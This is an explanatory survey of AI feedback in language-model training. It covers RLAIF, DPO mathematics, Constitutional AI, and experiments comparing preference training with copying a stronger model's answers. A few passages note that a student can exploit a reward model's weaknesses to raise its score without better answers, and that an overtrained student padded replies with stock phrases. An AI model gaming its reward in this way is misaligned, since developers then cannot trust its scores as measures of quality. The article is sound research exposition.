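# AI feedback between language models: the limits of one-way preference transfer and methods of two-way alignment

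## How one model's judgements are used to train another

AI feedback is the use of one language model's judgements to train another. A developer has a model write several answers to the same prompt, asks a second model which answer is better, and then trains the first model to produce answers like the preferred ones more often. In an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid human raters compare the answers. When a model compares them instead, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In its broad sense, RLAIF also includes methods that train directly on the model's labels, without reinforcement learning.

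In the ordinary form of the method, the judging model influences the trained model but does not itself change, however good or bad the trained model becomes. Some researchers have built two-way methods, in which the trained model's answers also change the judge or the material it works from. It is harder to show that this added influence improves the trained model than to show that the whole method does, because the one-way procedure it builds on already improves the model considerably.

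The student is the model being trained. A teacher is a model that produces something for the student to reproduce. A judge compares or scores answers but gives the student nothing to copy. Papers also call the judge a critic, labeler, evaluator or verifier. One model can fill two of these roles in the same experiment, and in some experiments the student is its own judge.

### Copying answers

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write an answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it.

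The simplest way to teach a model to answer well is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects training demonstrations, each a prompt with a good answer, and adjusts the weights so that those answers become more probable. For one answer, the quantity to minimise (the loss) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the $t$-th of the answer's $T$ tokens, $s_t$ is the prompt together with the answer's earlier tokens, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to that token. The logarithms are for convenience, since their sums are easier to handle than very small probabilities. Patel (2025) calculates in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* that a model guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would give a nine-token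 sentence a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹.

When the answers come from a teacher model, SFT is a form of distillation. *Beyond Output Matching* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes two common forms. The student trains either on text that the teacher wrote or to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Matching probabilities conveys more information per token, since the student also learns which other tokens the teacher assigned a high probability.

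*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives several reasons to train a model on comparisons between answers rather than on example answers, or demonstrations. Good demonstrations are expensive to collect, and a fixed set of them does not adapt when the developer's aims change. For qualities such as tone or harmlessness, there is often no single correct answer, but people find it easier to say which of two answers is better. The argument about expense applies only to human writers. A strong model can write demonstrations cheaply, so where one is available, the case for comparisons has to rest on other reasons.

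Rejection sampling, which Patel sets out step by step, falls between copying and comparing. The developer samples several answers from the student itself, ranks them, keeps the best and runs SFT on it. A judge can do the ranking. But the loss is still the one used for copying, and the student learns nothing about what was wrong with the discarded answers.

### Learning from comparisons

Preference training keeps the discarded answer. Its unit is the preference pair: a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). To turn such labels into something a model can train on, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of choosing one answer over another depends only on the gap between their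 scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The sign $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a reward of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with another reward. When a model supplies the labels, $r$ summarises that model's choices and measures the quality of an answer only to the extent that those choices do.

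In the standard pipeline the developer next trains a reward model to estimate $r$. This is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, and its weights $\phi$ come from maximising the probability of the observed labels under the formula above. The student then trains to write answers that score highly, without straying too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state an objective that amounts to making the following average as large as possible:

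$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\,\ell_\theta(x,y)\,\big], \qquad \text{where}\quad \ell_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, here over the prompts $x$ in a dataset and the answers $y$ that the student $\pi_\theta$ writes to them. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the student after SFT. The log-ratio $\ell_\theta$ is positive when the student is more likely than the reference model to write an answer, and negative when it is less likely. Its average over the student's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is zero when they assign the same probabilities and grows as the student writes more answers that the reference model rarely writes. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

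The penalty is used because the reward model is only an estimate, fitted to a particular kind of answer. Liu and colleagues explain that without a penalty, the student may exploit the reward model's weaknesses and improve its score without improving its answers. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the student from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

Maximising this objective usually takes reinforcement learning: the student writes answers, the reward model scores them, an algorithm nudges the weights, and the cycle repeats. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it, direct preference optimization (DPO). They start from a known result, that the best possible student under the objective has the form

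$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

That is, it takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies up the answers with high reward. If $\beta$ is 0.1, an answer that scores 0.1 above another becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to it as it was before. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, and computing it is impractical. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$, in which the awkward term depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

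$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\ell_\theta(x,y_w) - \ell_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The average now runs over the preference pairs, and $\ell_\theta$ is the same log-ratio as before. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the KL penalty still enters through the reference model, which appears in the denominator of each log-ratio.

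Suppose, for example, that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that since training began the student has become about 7.4 times as likely to write the chosen answer (a log-ratio of +2) and about a twentieth as likely to write the rejected one (a log-ratio of −3). The margin inside the logistic function is then 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The modelled preference is σ(0.5), or 0.62, so the student, read as a reward model, assigns a 62 per cent probability to the judge's label. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, 0.47. At the start of training both log-ratios were zero, so the modelled preference was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

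Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight equal to one minus the modelled preference, which is 0.38 in this case. If the judge had chosen the other answer, the weight would have been 0.62. A label that contradicts the student's current preference therefore gets more weight than one that confirms it, which helps when the label is right but does harm when it is wrong.

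DPO and reinforcement learning also differ in whose answers the student learns from. In reinforcement learning, the student keeps writing new answers as it trains. These are called on-policy data because they come from the student's current version. Basic DPO uses a fixed set of answer pairs, which may become less and less like what the student would write as training goes on. In the original DPO experiments, on models of up to six billion parameters (weights), DPO did at least as well as the reinforcement-learning pipeline at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue.

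### Constitutional AI

Rafailov and colleagues wrote their formulas for human labels, but the mathematics doesn't depend on who supplies them. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had already used a model to supply labels in *Constitutional AI*, the paper that introduced RLAIF. The group, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, without using any human labels of harm. Instead, people supplied a list of 16 short principles (the "constitution") and some worked examples for the models' prompts.

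Their method begins by training a model to imitate rewritten answers. The researchers took a model that had been trained with human feedback only to be helpful, and gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of these, and a model generated the rest. Four times for each prompt, the researchers drew a principle at random, asked the model to criticise its latest answer using that principle, and asked it to rewrite the answer. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model (one trained only to predict text) on a mix of the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. For large models, skipping the criticism made no noticeable difference.

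The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each prompt, and a judge, normally a pretrained language model, received the conversation, one principle and the two answers as options (A) and (B). One of the principles asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say." The researchers used the probabilities the judge gave to (A) and (B) as the label, so the label showed how close the comparison was. This worked much better than all-or-nothing labels. When the judge reasoned in writing first, it was nearly always close to certain, and the researchers had to limit its probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent to keep the student from learning extreme answers.

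The 182,831 comparisons from this judge and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness were used to train one reward model, which then provided the reward for training the student with reinforcement learning. The first RLAIF system therefore combined AI labels for harm with human labels for helpfulness. It was also one-way, because nothing the student wrote changed the judge's weights or the principles in its prompt.

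Crowdworkers rated the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels of harm. But Bai and colleagues note that the earlier instructions for labelling harm had probably led raters to reward evasive answers, while the crowdworkers who scored the final models were told to prefer answers that engaged with the request. Part of the advantage may therefore come from a better statement of what was wanted, which is easy to change when it is a written principle, rather than from the model's skill as a judge. The paper also reports that a student trained too much added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts.

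### AI feedback in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic still trains its Claude models partly in this way. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a long document explaining the values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic said that Claude uses this document to produce training data, which Anthropic can use to train later Claude models. The data includes rankings of possible answers, which are preference labels, and answers that fit those values. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety and capability report that accompanied its release, lists both reinforcement learning from human feedback and reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

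Later documents describe the method less explicitly but suggest the same practice. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, the training data included synthetic data from other models, and the grader in a reinforcement-learning task may be a language model or a fixed rule. The company still has people choose preferred answers. Anthropic's (2026) October summaries of the Claude 5.5 models again list synthetic data from other models. These accounts show that developers use models' judgements alongside human ones to train leading systems, but they do not give the proportions or identify which model judged which student.

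According to the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (a different work from the survey by Liu and colleagues), developers of open models commonly distil training data from closed commercial models. The textbook adds that laboratories often train a large model for internal use, to help strengthen their other models.

Much of the research published in 2026 uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria against which a judge scores a single answer. The score serves as the reward, so the judge doesn't need a second answer for comparison. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) explains that rubrics are useful for open-ended tasks because a single check of correctness often reveals too little about quality. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash marked each answer against about seven expert-written criteria per prompt. Judging cost about $12 for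 fifty training steps. The student's average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. In *Rubricon* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, on 1,204 health prompts, with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scoring its answers throughout. This is a clear example of one-way transfer, because the Gemini model learned nothing from the result.

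### Who is stronger, and what can change

How much a student model can gain depends on how capable its judge is relative to it. A stronger judge's labels can contain knowledge the student lacks. The usual example is a large commercial model scoring the outputs of a small open one. The stronger model could instead write the answers for the student to copy.

A judge that is the same model as the student, or a close relative as in Constitutional AI, adds no outside capability, so any gain must have another source. The model may be better at recognising a good answer than at writing one. The judge's prompt may also contain guidance, such as a constitutional principle, that the student does not see when it answers. Training then builds that guidance into the student's weights.

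When the judge is weaker than the student, the arrangement is called weak-to-strong supervision. Some of the judge's labels are mistakes that the student could have avoided unaided, so the result depends on whether the student learns only the intended task or learns the mistakes as well. Researchers study this arrangement seriously because the developer of the most capable model has no stronger judge to use. Bai and colleagues thought AI supervision might keep working as models improve if the supervisor's capability grew in proportion to the student's and the supervisor stayed faithful to its developers' goals. A weaker judge has already fallen behind the student in capability.

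In all three cases the judge can stay fixed. Alignment becomes two-way when the student's answers or judgements also change the teacher, the judge or the examples they use. ("Bidirectional alignment" can also mean the mutual adaptation of people and AI systems, or BiAlign, a method by Qin and colleagues that trains a student to share its teacher's preferences over the worked examples in a prompt.) Ordinary reinforcement learning is still one-way, even though the student writes new answers at every step, because a frozen judge scores them all by the same standard. A fair test of a two-way method therefore compares it with a run in which the student's answers are equally fresh but nothing from the student changes the teacher, the judge or the examples.

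The simplest part of the judge to change is its prompt, which may contain instructions, a rubric or in-context demonstrations (worked examples that alter a model's behaviour without altering its weights). CycleAlign, in which two models rank the same answers, updates the demonstrations. Other methods update the rubric. According to *Rubrics on Trial*, DR Tulu revises its rubrics alongside the student and adds newly discovered information to them. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student also writes the rubrics for its own further training. The method in *Rubrics on Trial* improves its rubrics before the student's training begins, so the student has no part in shaping them.

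A developer can also change the weights of the teacher or the judge, which takes more compute. They can retrain a reward model on the student's current answers, or train a teacher according to how well its student learns. The last option is to keep both models fixed and change the training data, replacing demonstrations with the student's own answers as those become better.

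## Why feedback can add little to copying the stronger model's answers

The usual case for AI feedback is that it does well compared with human feedback. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained small models from Google's PaLM 2 family on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in conversation, and giving harmless ones. A much larger PaLM 2 model judged pairs of answers. Because language models tend to favour one position, the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They fitted a reward model to these labels and used it to train the small models with reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained other small models the same way with human labels.

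Human raters preferred the student trained with AI feedback to the SFT model it started from 71 per cent of the time on summaries and 63 per cent on helpful replies. The figures for human feedback were 73 and 64 per cent, and the differences were not statistically significant. Raters judged 88 per cent of the AI-feedback student's replies harmless, against 76 per cent with human feedback and 64 per cent for the SFT model. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

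The judge did not have to be larger than the student. When the judge was the same size as the student, its agreement with human preferences on summaries fell from 78.0 to 62.7 per cent, but raters preferred the trained student to the SFT model 68 per cent of the time. In a run on helpful replies, the judge was the same model the student started from. Its scores, from 1 to 10, were used directly as the reward, without a separate reward model, and the student won 66 per cent of comparisons.

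None of these comparisons included a student trained to copy the large model's answers. The SFT model for summaries had learned from summaries that people wrote. These were rather poor examples, since raters preferred the AI-feedback student's summaries to them 79 per cent of the time. A developer with access to a strong model can ask it to judge answers or to write them, and Lee and colleagues' results don't show which is the better use.

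### Copying the judge instead

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) compared the two uses directly in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They took about 46,000 single instructions from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations whose answers came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They had two stronger models, GPT-4 and an early Claude, answer the same instructions. Any of the three models could serve as the teacher, and GPT-4 and Claude also served as judges. The students were pretrained open models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

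In the feedback pipeline, the researchers first trained a student by SFT on a teacher's answers to 10 per cent of the prompts. For each remaining prompt, they paired an answer from the student with one from the teacher, asked the judge to choose between them, and ran DPO on the resulting pairs. In the copying condition, they trained the student by SFT on a teacher's answers to all the prompts. The smaller SFT share put the feedback pipeline at little disadvantage, since in a check, Llama 7B improved little when it copied all the answers rather than a tenth of them.

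The test was AlpacaEval, in which a model compares the student's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older version of GPT-3. Sharma and colleagues used the same model, with the same prompt, to label the training pairs and to grade the test. This should have favoured feedback, because the student was trained on the preferences of the model that graded it.

With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, feedback from GPT-4 or Claude raised the win rate by over 10 points for most base models, though not for Llama 7B with GPT-4's feedback. But students that copied the judge's own answers, without any feedback, matched or beat the models trained with feedback. When one strong model both wrote the first-stage answers and judged the pairs, feedback added little or nothing to copying, so most of its apparent benefit had come from compensating for a weak teacher.

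The researchers also tried reinforcement learning on a Mistral model. It gained at most 3.4 points over the GPT-3.5 starting point, compared with 14.4 for DPO, and neither method did as well as copying GPT-4's answers. They suspect that a limited computing budget held reinforcement learning back, so this result is weak evidence. The lack of human ratings is a more serious limitation. GPT-4 graded the models that had copied it, and it may give higher scores to text that resembles its own.

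Sharma and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to human feedback, since people find it easier to compare good answers than to write them. They suggest that for a language model, judging could even cost more than writing, because the judge has to read two answers first. But when Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) later used GPT-4o to prepare school mathematics data for *Balancing the Budget*, they paid $0.0023 for each demonstration and only $0.0011 for each preference label.

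### What preferences can reach

To explain their result, Sharma and colleagues use a bandit problem, a toy setting with a fixed list of actions and a reward for each. Their 100 actions stand for 100 possible answers, ordered from worst to best. The teacher mostly picks actions around the 80th percentile and the student around the 40th. One student learns by copying 500,000 of the teacher's actions. Another draws 500,000 pairs of its own actions, and the researchers use the true reward to label the better action in each pair. They fit a reward model to these labels, then use the formula behind DPO, with $\beta$ at 0.1, to compute the best student under that reward model. Feedback improves the student but leaves it well below the teacher, and copying produces a better student.

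The formula shows why, because it multiplies the probabilities the student already has. Take some illustrative numbers, simpler than those in the paper. Suppose the student's choices follow a bell curve centred on rank 40 with a standard deviation of 5, and the reward rises by 0.025 with each rank. The best student under the formula then follows a bell curve of the same width, centred on

$$40 + \frac{5^2 \times 0.025}{0.1} = 46.25$$

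To centre the curve on 80, a developer would have to cut $\beta$ to about 0.016. But the student's own draws would give the reward model almost nothing to learn from near 80, since the best of a million draws would usually be near rank 64. Above that rank, the reward model's scores are guesses, and a weakly anchored student will exploit the errors. Sharma and colleagues give this reason for not simply lowering $\beta$. They add that the outcome could be reversed if the student sometimes wrote better answers than the teacher's, because feedback could pick those out, whereas copying reproduces the teacher's bad answers along with its good ones.

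The student in the bandit model compares only its own actions, whereas every pair in the experiments contained a teacher's answer, because Sharma and colleagues had found that this worked better. The bandit still explains fairly well why copying GPT-4 did as well or better when GPT-3.5 was the teacher, since the answers in those pairs reached only about GPT-3.5's level. But it doesn't explain the runs with GPT-4 as both teacher and judge, where feedback added almost nothing even though the preference data included GPT-4's own answers.

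A more likely explanation for those runs is that the feedback was redundant with SFT. If GPT-4 nearly always prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker student, its labels mostly identify which model wrote which answer. Training on them teaches the student to write more like GPT-4, which SFT was already teaching it.

A further experiment also suggests that the sampled answers were not the main constraint. Because Llama 7B had gained so little from feedback, the researchers wondered whether its answers were too poor to learn from. They therefore exchanged its preference data with that of Mistral 7B:

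| Student | Llama 7B's preference data | Mistral 7B's preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Changing the data moved each win rate by 2.6 points, and each score has a standard error of about 1.7. The gap between the two students was 23.5 points on either dataset. A student's gain evidently depended far more on its base model than on whose answers the judge compared. If these pairs were built in the usual way, though, each still contained a GPT-3.5 answer and changing the data replaced only the other answer, which would make the effect of the data look smaller than it is.

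### Copying first can put answers out of reach

Developers who want a small model often distil a large one first and then run preference training on the result. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue for the opposite order. Distillation tends to preserve a teacher's common behaviours and lose its rare ones, which they describe as low recall. If a lost behaviour is desirable, preference training has trouble restoring it, because the student seldom produces it for the judge to reward. The KL penalty, which now measures distance from the distilled model, also penalises the student for moving towards the lost behaviour.

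The first of these obstacles is the bandit's problem again. The second depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose the distilled model would write an answer once in a million attempts, and the student learns to write it once in ten. The log-ratio is 11.5, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty is 1.15, which a strong preference can outweigh. The penalty becomes infinite only if the distilled model's probability is exactly zero, and Cha and Cho accept that this is rare.

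They argue that DPO's training signal disappears when the reference model gives the chosen answer a very low probability, but this is not true at the start of training. The student and the reference model are then identical, so every pair gets a weight of 0.5, however rare the chosen answer. The weight shrinks as the student improves on that pair. Suppose the reference model makes the chosen answer a million times less likely than the rejected one. By the time the student gives the two answers equal probability, the weight has fallen to about 0.2 if $\beta$ is 0.1, and to about one in a million if $\beta$ is 1. Training can therefore stall when a large $\beta$ holds the student close to the reference model, but it need not stall when $\beta$ is small.

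Cha and Cho's experiments favour preference training before distillation. In the first experiment, the models generate points on a plane. The true distribution has eight clusters, the larger model covers six, and the distilled model covers three or four. The researchers rewarded points near one chosen cluster and ran each setting 20 times. Aligning the larger model before distilling it gave higher rewards and steadier results than the reverse order, with both reinforcement learning and DPO.

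They then repeated the comparison on the SmolLM2 language models. Averaged over three runs, aligning a model with 360 million parameters and then distilling it into one with 135 million did better than distilling first. But aligning first also meant doing the preference training in a model nearly three times as large, so the advantage may come from size instead of recall. The result is also harder to interpret because the reward was higher for text to which a conservatively trained model assigned high probability, which is a poor stand-in for a rare but desirable behaviour.

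Even so, the advice fits Sharma and colleagues' findings quite well. If copying is an efficient way to pass on good behaviour, a developer can use the feedback to train the teacher and then train the small model to copy the teacher's answers.

### Learning from the gap between weak answers

Feedback can do more than choose among the answers in its data. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) show that two poor answers can be useful to a good student. They hypothesize that a student can learn from the difference in quality between two answers (the delta) even when both are worse than what it already writes.

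The researchers' simplest test counted bold headings. A Llama model with three billion parameters initially wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that favored an answer with three headings over one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model made almost every word a heading. When the researchers reversed the preference, the average fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it hardly changed.

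This differs from the bandit, in which the student can only shift probability among a fixed set of actions. A language model's answers all depend on the same parameters, so a change that makes one answer more likely also affects answers that appear nowhere in the data. The student learned a direction of change from the data and went far beyond every example in that direction, much further than anyone would want.

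Geng and colleagues found the same pattern with general quality. They took UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, removed every answer by a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger, and trained the larger Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. The 8B model averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before this training, 56.1 after SFT on the chosen answers, and 64.5 when trained instead with DPO on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

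Geng and colleagues' largest test began from the SFT version of Tülu 3, an openly documented model with 8 billion parameters. The original Tülu recipe uses answers from several models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and has GPT-4o judge them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues used no judge. They always took the chosen answer from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. The student's average score over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 using the original data. In a related comparison, DPO with the 3-billion model's answers as the chosen ones produced larger gains than SFT on answers from a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters.

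They also prove a version of the claim for a simple classifier. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine similarity between a model's parameters and the correct ones, so that a perfect model scores 1. The student has $\alpha_0$, the better teacher $\alpha_c$ and the worse teacher $\alpha_r$. Training towards the better teacher's labels and away from the worse one's can improve the student, given enough dimensions and a suitable amount of training, if

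$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\varepsilon > 0$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. Neither teacher has to be better than the student. With teachers at 0.5 and 0.3 and a student at 0.8, the first term is 0.072, and the student can improve as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 0.09. For a student at 0.95 the limit falls to about 0.02. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular and $\varepsilon$ is close to zero. Language models that learned from similar text may well share errors, so the assumption is less safe for them.

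This supports preference training, but it gives little support for using an AI judge. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset, it agreed with the rule "the larger model is better" 80.5 per cent of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the rule. The gain came from the contrast between the answers, which the rule could label without an AI judge.

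The comparison with SFT on the 72-billion model's answers also needs care, because the Tülu student had already trained on answers from people and from GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that it may have had little left to learn from more copying. This earlier training also makes the original Tülu recipe a rough test of Sharma and colleagues' central claim. After the student had copied strong answers, preference training on pairs judged by GPT-4o still added 5.8 points. The test is only rough because the SFT answers came from several sources and the score is an average of benchmarks rather than a judge's preference.

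The student got worse when it was trained on pairs contrasting the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers with those of the 32-billion or 14-billion model. The probabilities of both answers fell during that training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was suppressing answers better than the student's own.

### Fresh answers and token-by-token targets

Another reply to Sharma and colleagues is that a fixed set of pairs is a poor way to use a judge. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) have the student write two new answers at every step. The judge chooses one, the student receives a single DPO update, and the updated student writes the next pair. They used the smallest PaLM 2 model as the student and a large one as the judge.

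Human raters preferred summaries from this online version 64 per cent of the time and those from ordinary DPO 8 per cent of the time, with ties in the rest. The split was 59 to 20 on helpful replies and 60 to 4 on harmless ones. But ordinary DPO had learned from human labels collected in advance, so the experiment changed both the source of the labels and whether the answers were fresh. In a four-way comparison on summaries, raters chose online DPO 58 per cent of the time and standard RLAIF 3 per cent. Standard RLAIF also trains on fresh answers, but it scores them with a reward model fitted beforehand, so some of the advantage may come from getting labels directly from the judge. Lee and colleagues had similarly found that, 60 per cent of the time, raters preferred students that the judge scored directly to students trained through a reward model.

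Fresh answers solve part of the bandit's problem, because the student draws higher-ranked answers as it improves and the judge can label them. But Guo and colleagues keep the original SFT model as the reference, so the anchor does not move. If the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the best student for a given $\beta$ is the same as before, at rank 46.25 in the illustration above. The feedback on higher-ranked answers does become more accurate, which makes it safer to lower $\beta$. Guo and colleagues' human evaluation also has no student that copied the large model's answers, so it does not show whether that model is better used for feedback or for answers to copy.

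In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 learns to write plans for alignment experiments, with the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert judge. The paper treats the performance reached by training directly on Opus 4.5's scores as the maximum possible. Sharma and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt this, since a student trained to copy Opus 4.5's own plans might do better.

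On-policy distillation gives up the preference label altogether. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) is the paper researchers usually cite for it. The student writes an answer, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token at every point in that answer. The student then trains to match them. One common form of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\big\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

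where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $s_t$ is the prompt with the student's answer so far. The teacher corrects every token and can raise the probability of tokens the student did not choose, so the student does not have to produce a good answer by luck before it can learn from one. Unlike ordinary copying, the method also trains the student on its own text, including its mistakes.

Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, give some evidence that preferences travel better this way. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model by 0.34 points. It raised a 1.8-billion one by only 0.07 and lowered a 500-million one by 0.02. Their alternative uses two copies of a larger teacher, one from before DPO and one from after. On text the student has written, each possible next token $a_t$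 receives the score

$$\beta\,\big[\log \pi_{\text{after}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big]$$

which is positive if preference training made the teacher more likely to use that token. The student learns to favour tokens with high scores. In the full version it first learns to match the teacher's probabilities, and the two small models then gained 0.60 and 0.21 points. The gain mixes copying with feedback, and the method needs the teacher's probabilities as well as its text.

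The value of feedback also depends on the teacher giving good advice partway through the student's answer. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that a teacher is less reliable once the student has made an error. Its remedy is to cut the answer short, give the student a critique and the reference answer, and have it rewrite the rest. The teacher gets the same feedback when it scores the rewrite. In tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student, withholding the feedback from the teacher lowered average accuracy by 1.19 points, and removing the critique from the feedback lowered it by 5.90. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) and *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) focus on the failures of on-policy distillation.

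### Whether the result holds for newer models

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 compared copying with preference training on newer students, with conflicting results. In *Capturing Nuanced Preferences*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 student with a 9-billion-parameter teacher, and on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher.

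| Student and test | Before training | Copying the teacher's text | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 42.0 | 46.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemma 2, the same corrected for length | 39.5 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| Gemma 2, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 51.6 | 55.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 29.0 | 30.0 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3, the same corrected for length | 27.8 | 29.5 | 31.4 |
| Llama 3, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 57.1 | 60.9 | 61.6 |

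DPO is ahead in every row, usually by one or two points. Its one large lead, 7.6 points for Gemma 2, falls to 0.9 after correcting for the judge's bias toward long answers. These student models were also already capable before training, whereas Sharma and colleagues began with models that could only predict text.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), copying the chosen answers in UltraFeedback through SFT left Mistral 7B below 2 per cent on both versions of the AlpacaEval score, while DPO reached 9.4 and 16.8 per cent. The researchers' explanation is that the dataset's builders designed it for comparisons and that its chosen answers make poor demonstrations. If so, the result supports the view that copying is only as good as the answers copied. In *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026), by contrast, DPO on a fixed dataset often failed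 to surpass SFT on larger models such as Llama 3.1 8B, and it needed an SFT model to start from.

Raghavendra and colleagues help explain the disagreement, because they varied the amount of each kind of data. In more than 1,000 training runs on models with under 10 billion parameters, they divided a fixed number of examples between demonstrations and preference pairs. Below 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more data, the best mixtures were weighted towards preference pairs. On summaries, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

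Their mathematics experiment is fairly close to Sharma and colleagues' matched condition, since GPT-4o supplied both the demonstrations and the preference labels. Preference data still helped, but a model trained on preference data alone barely learned to reason step by step in the required format, even after 10,000 pairs. Using a tenth of that budget for demonstrations fixed most of the problem.

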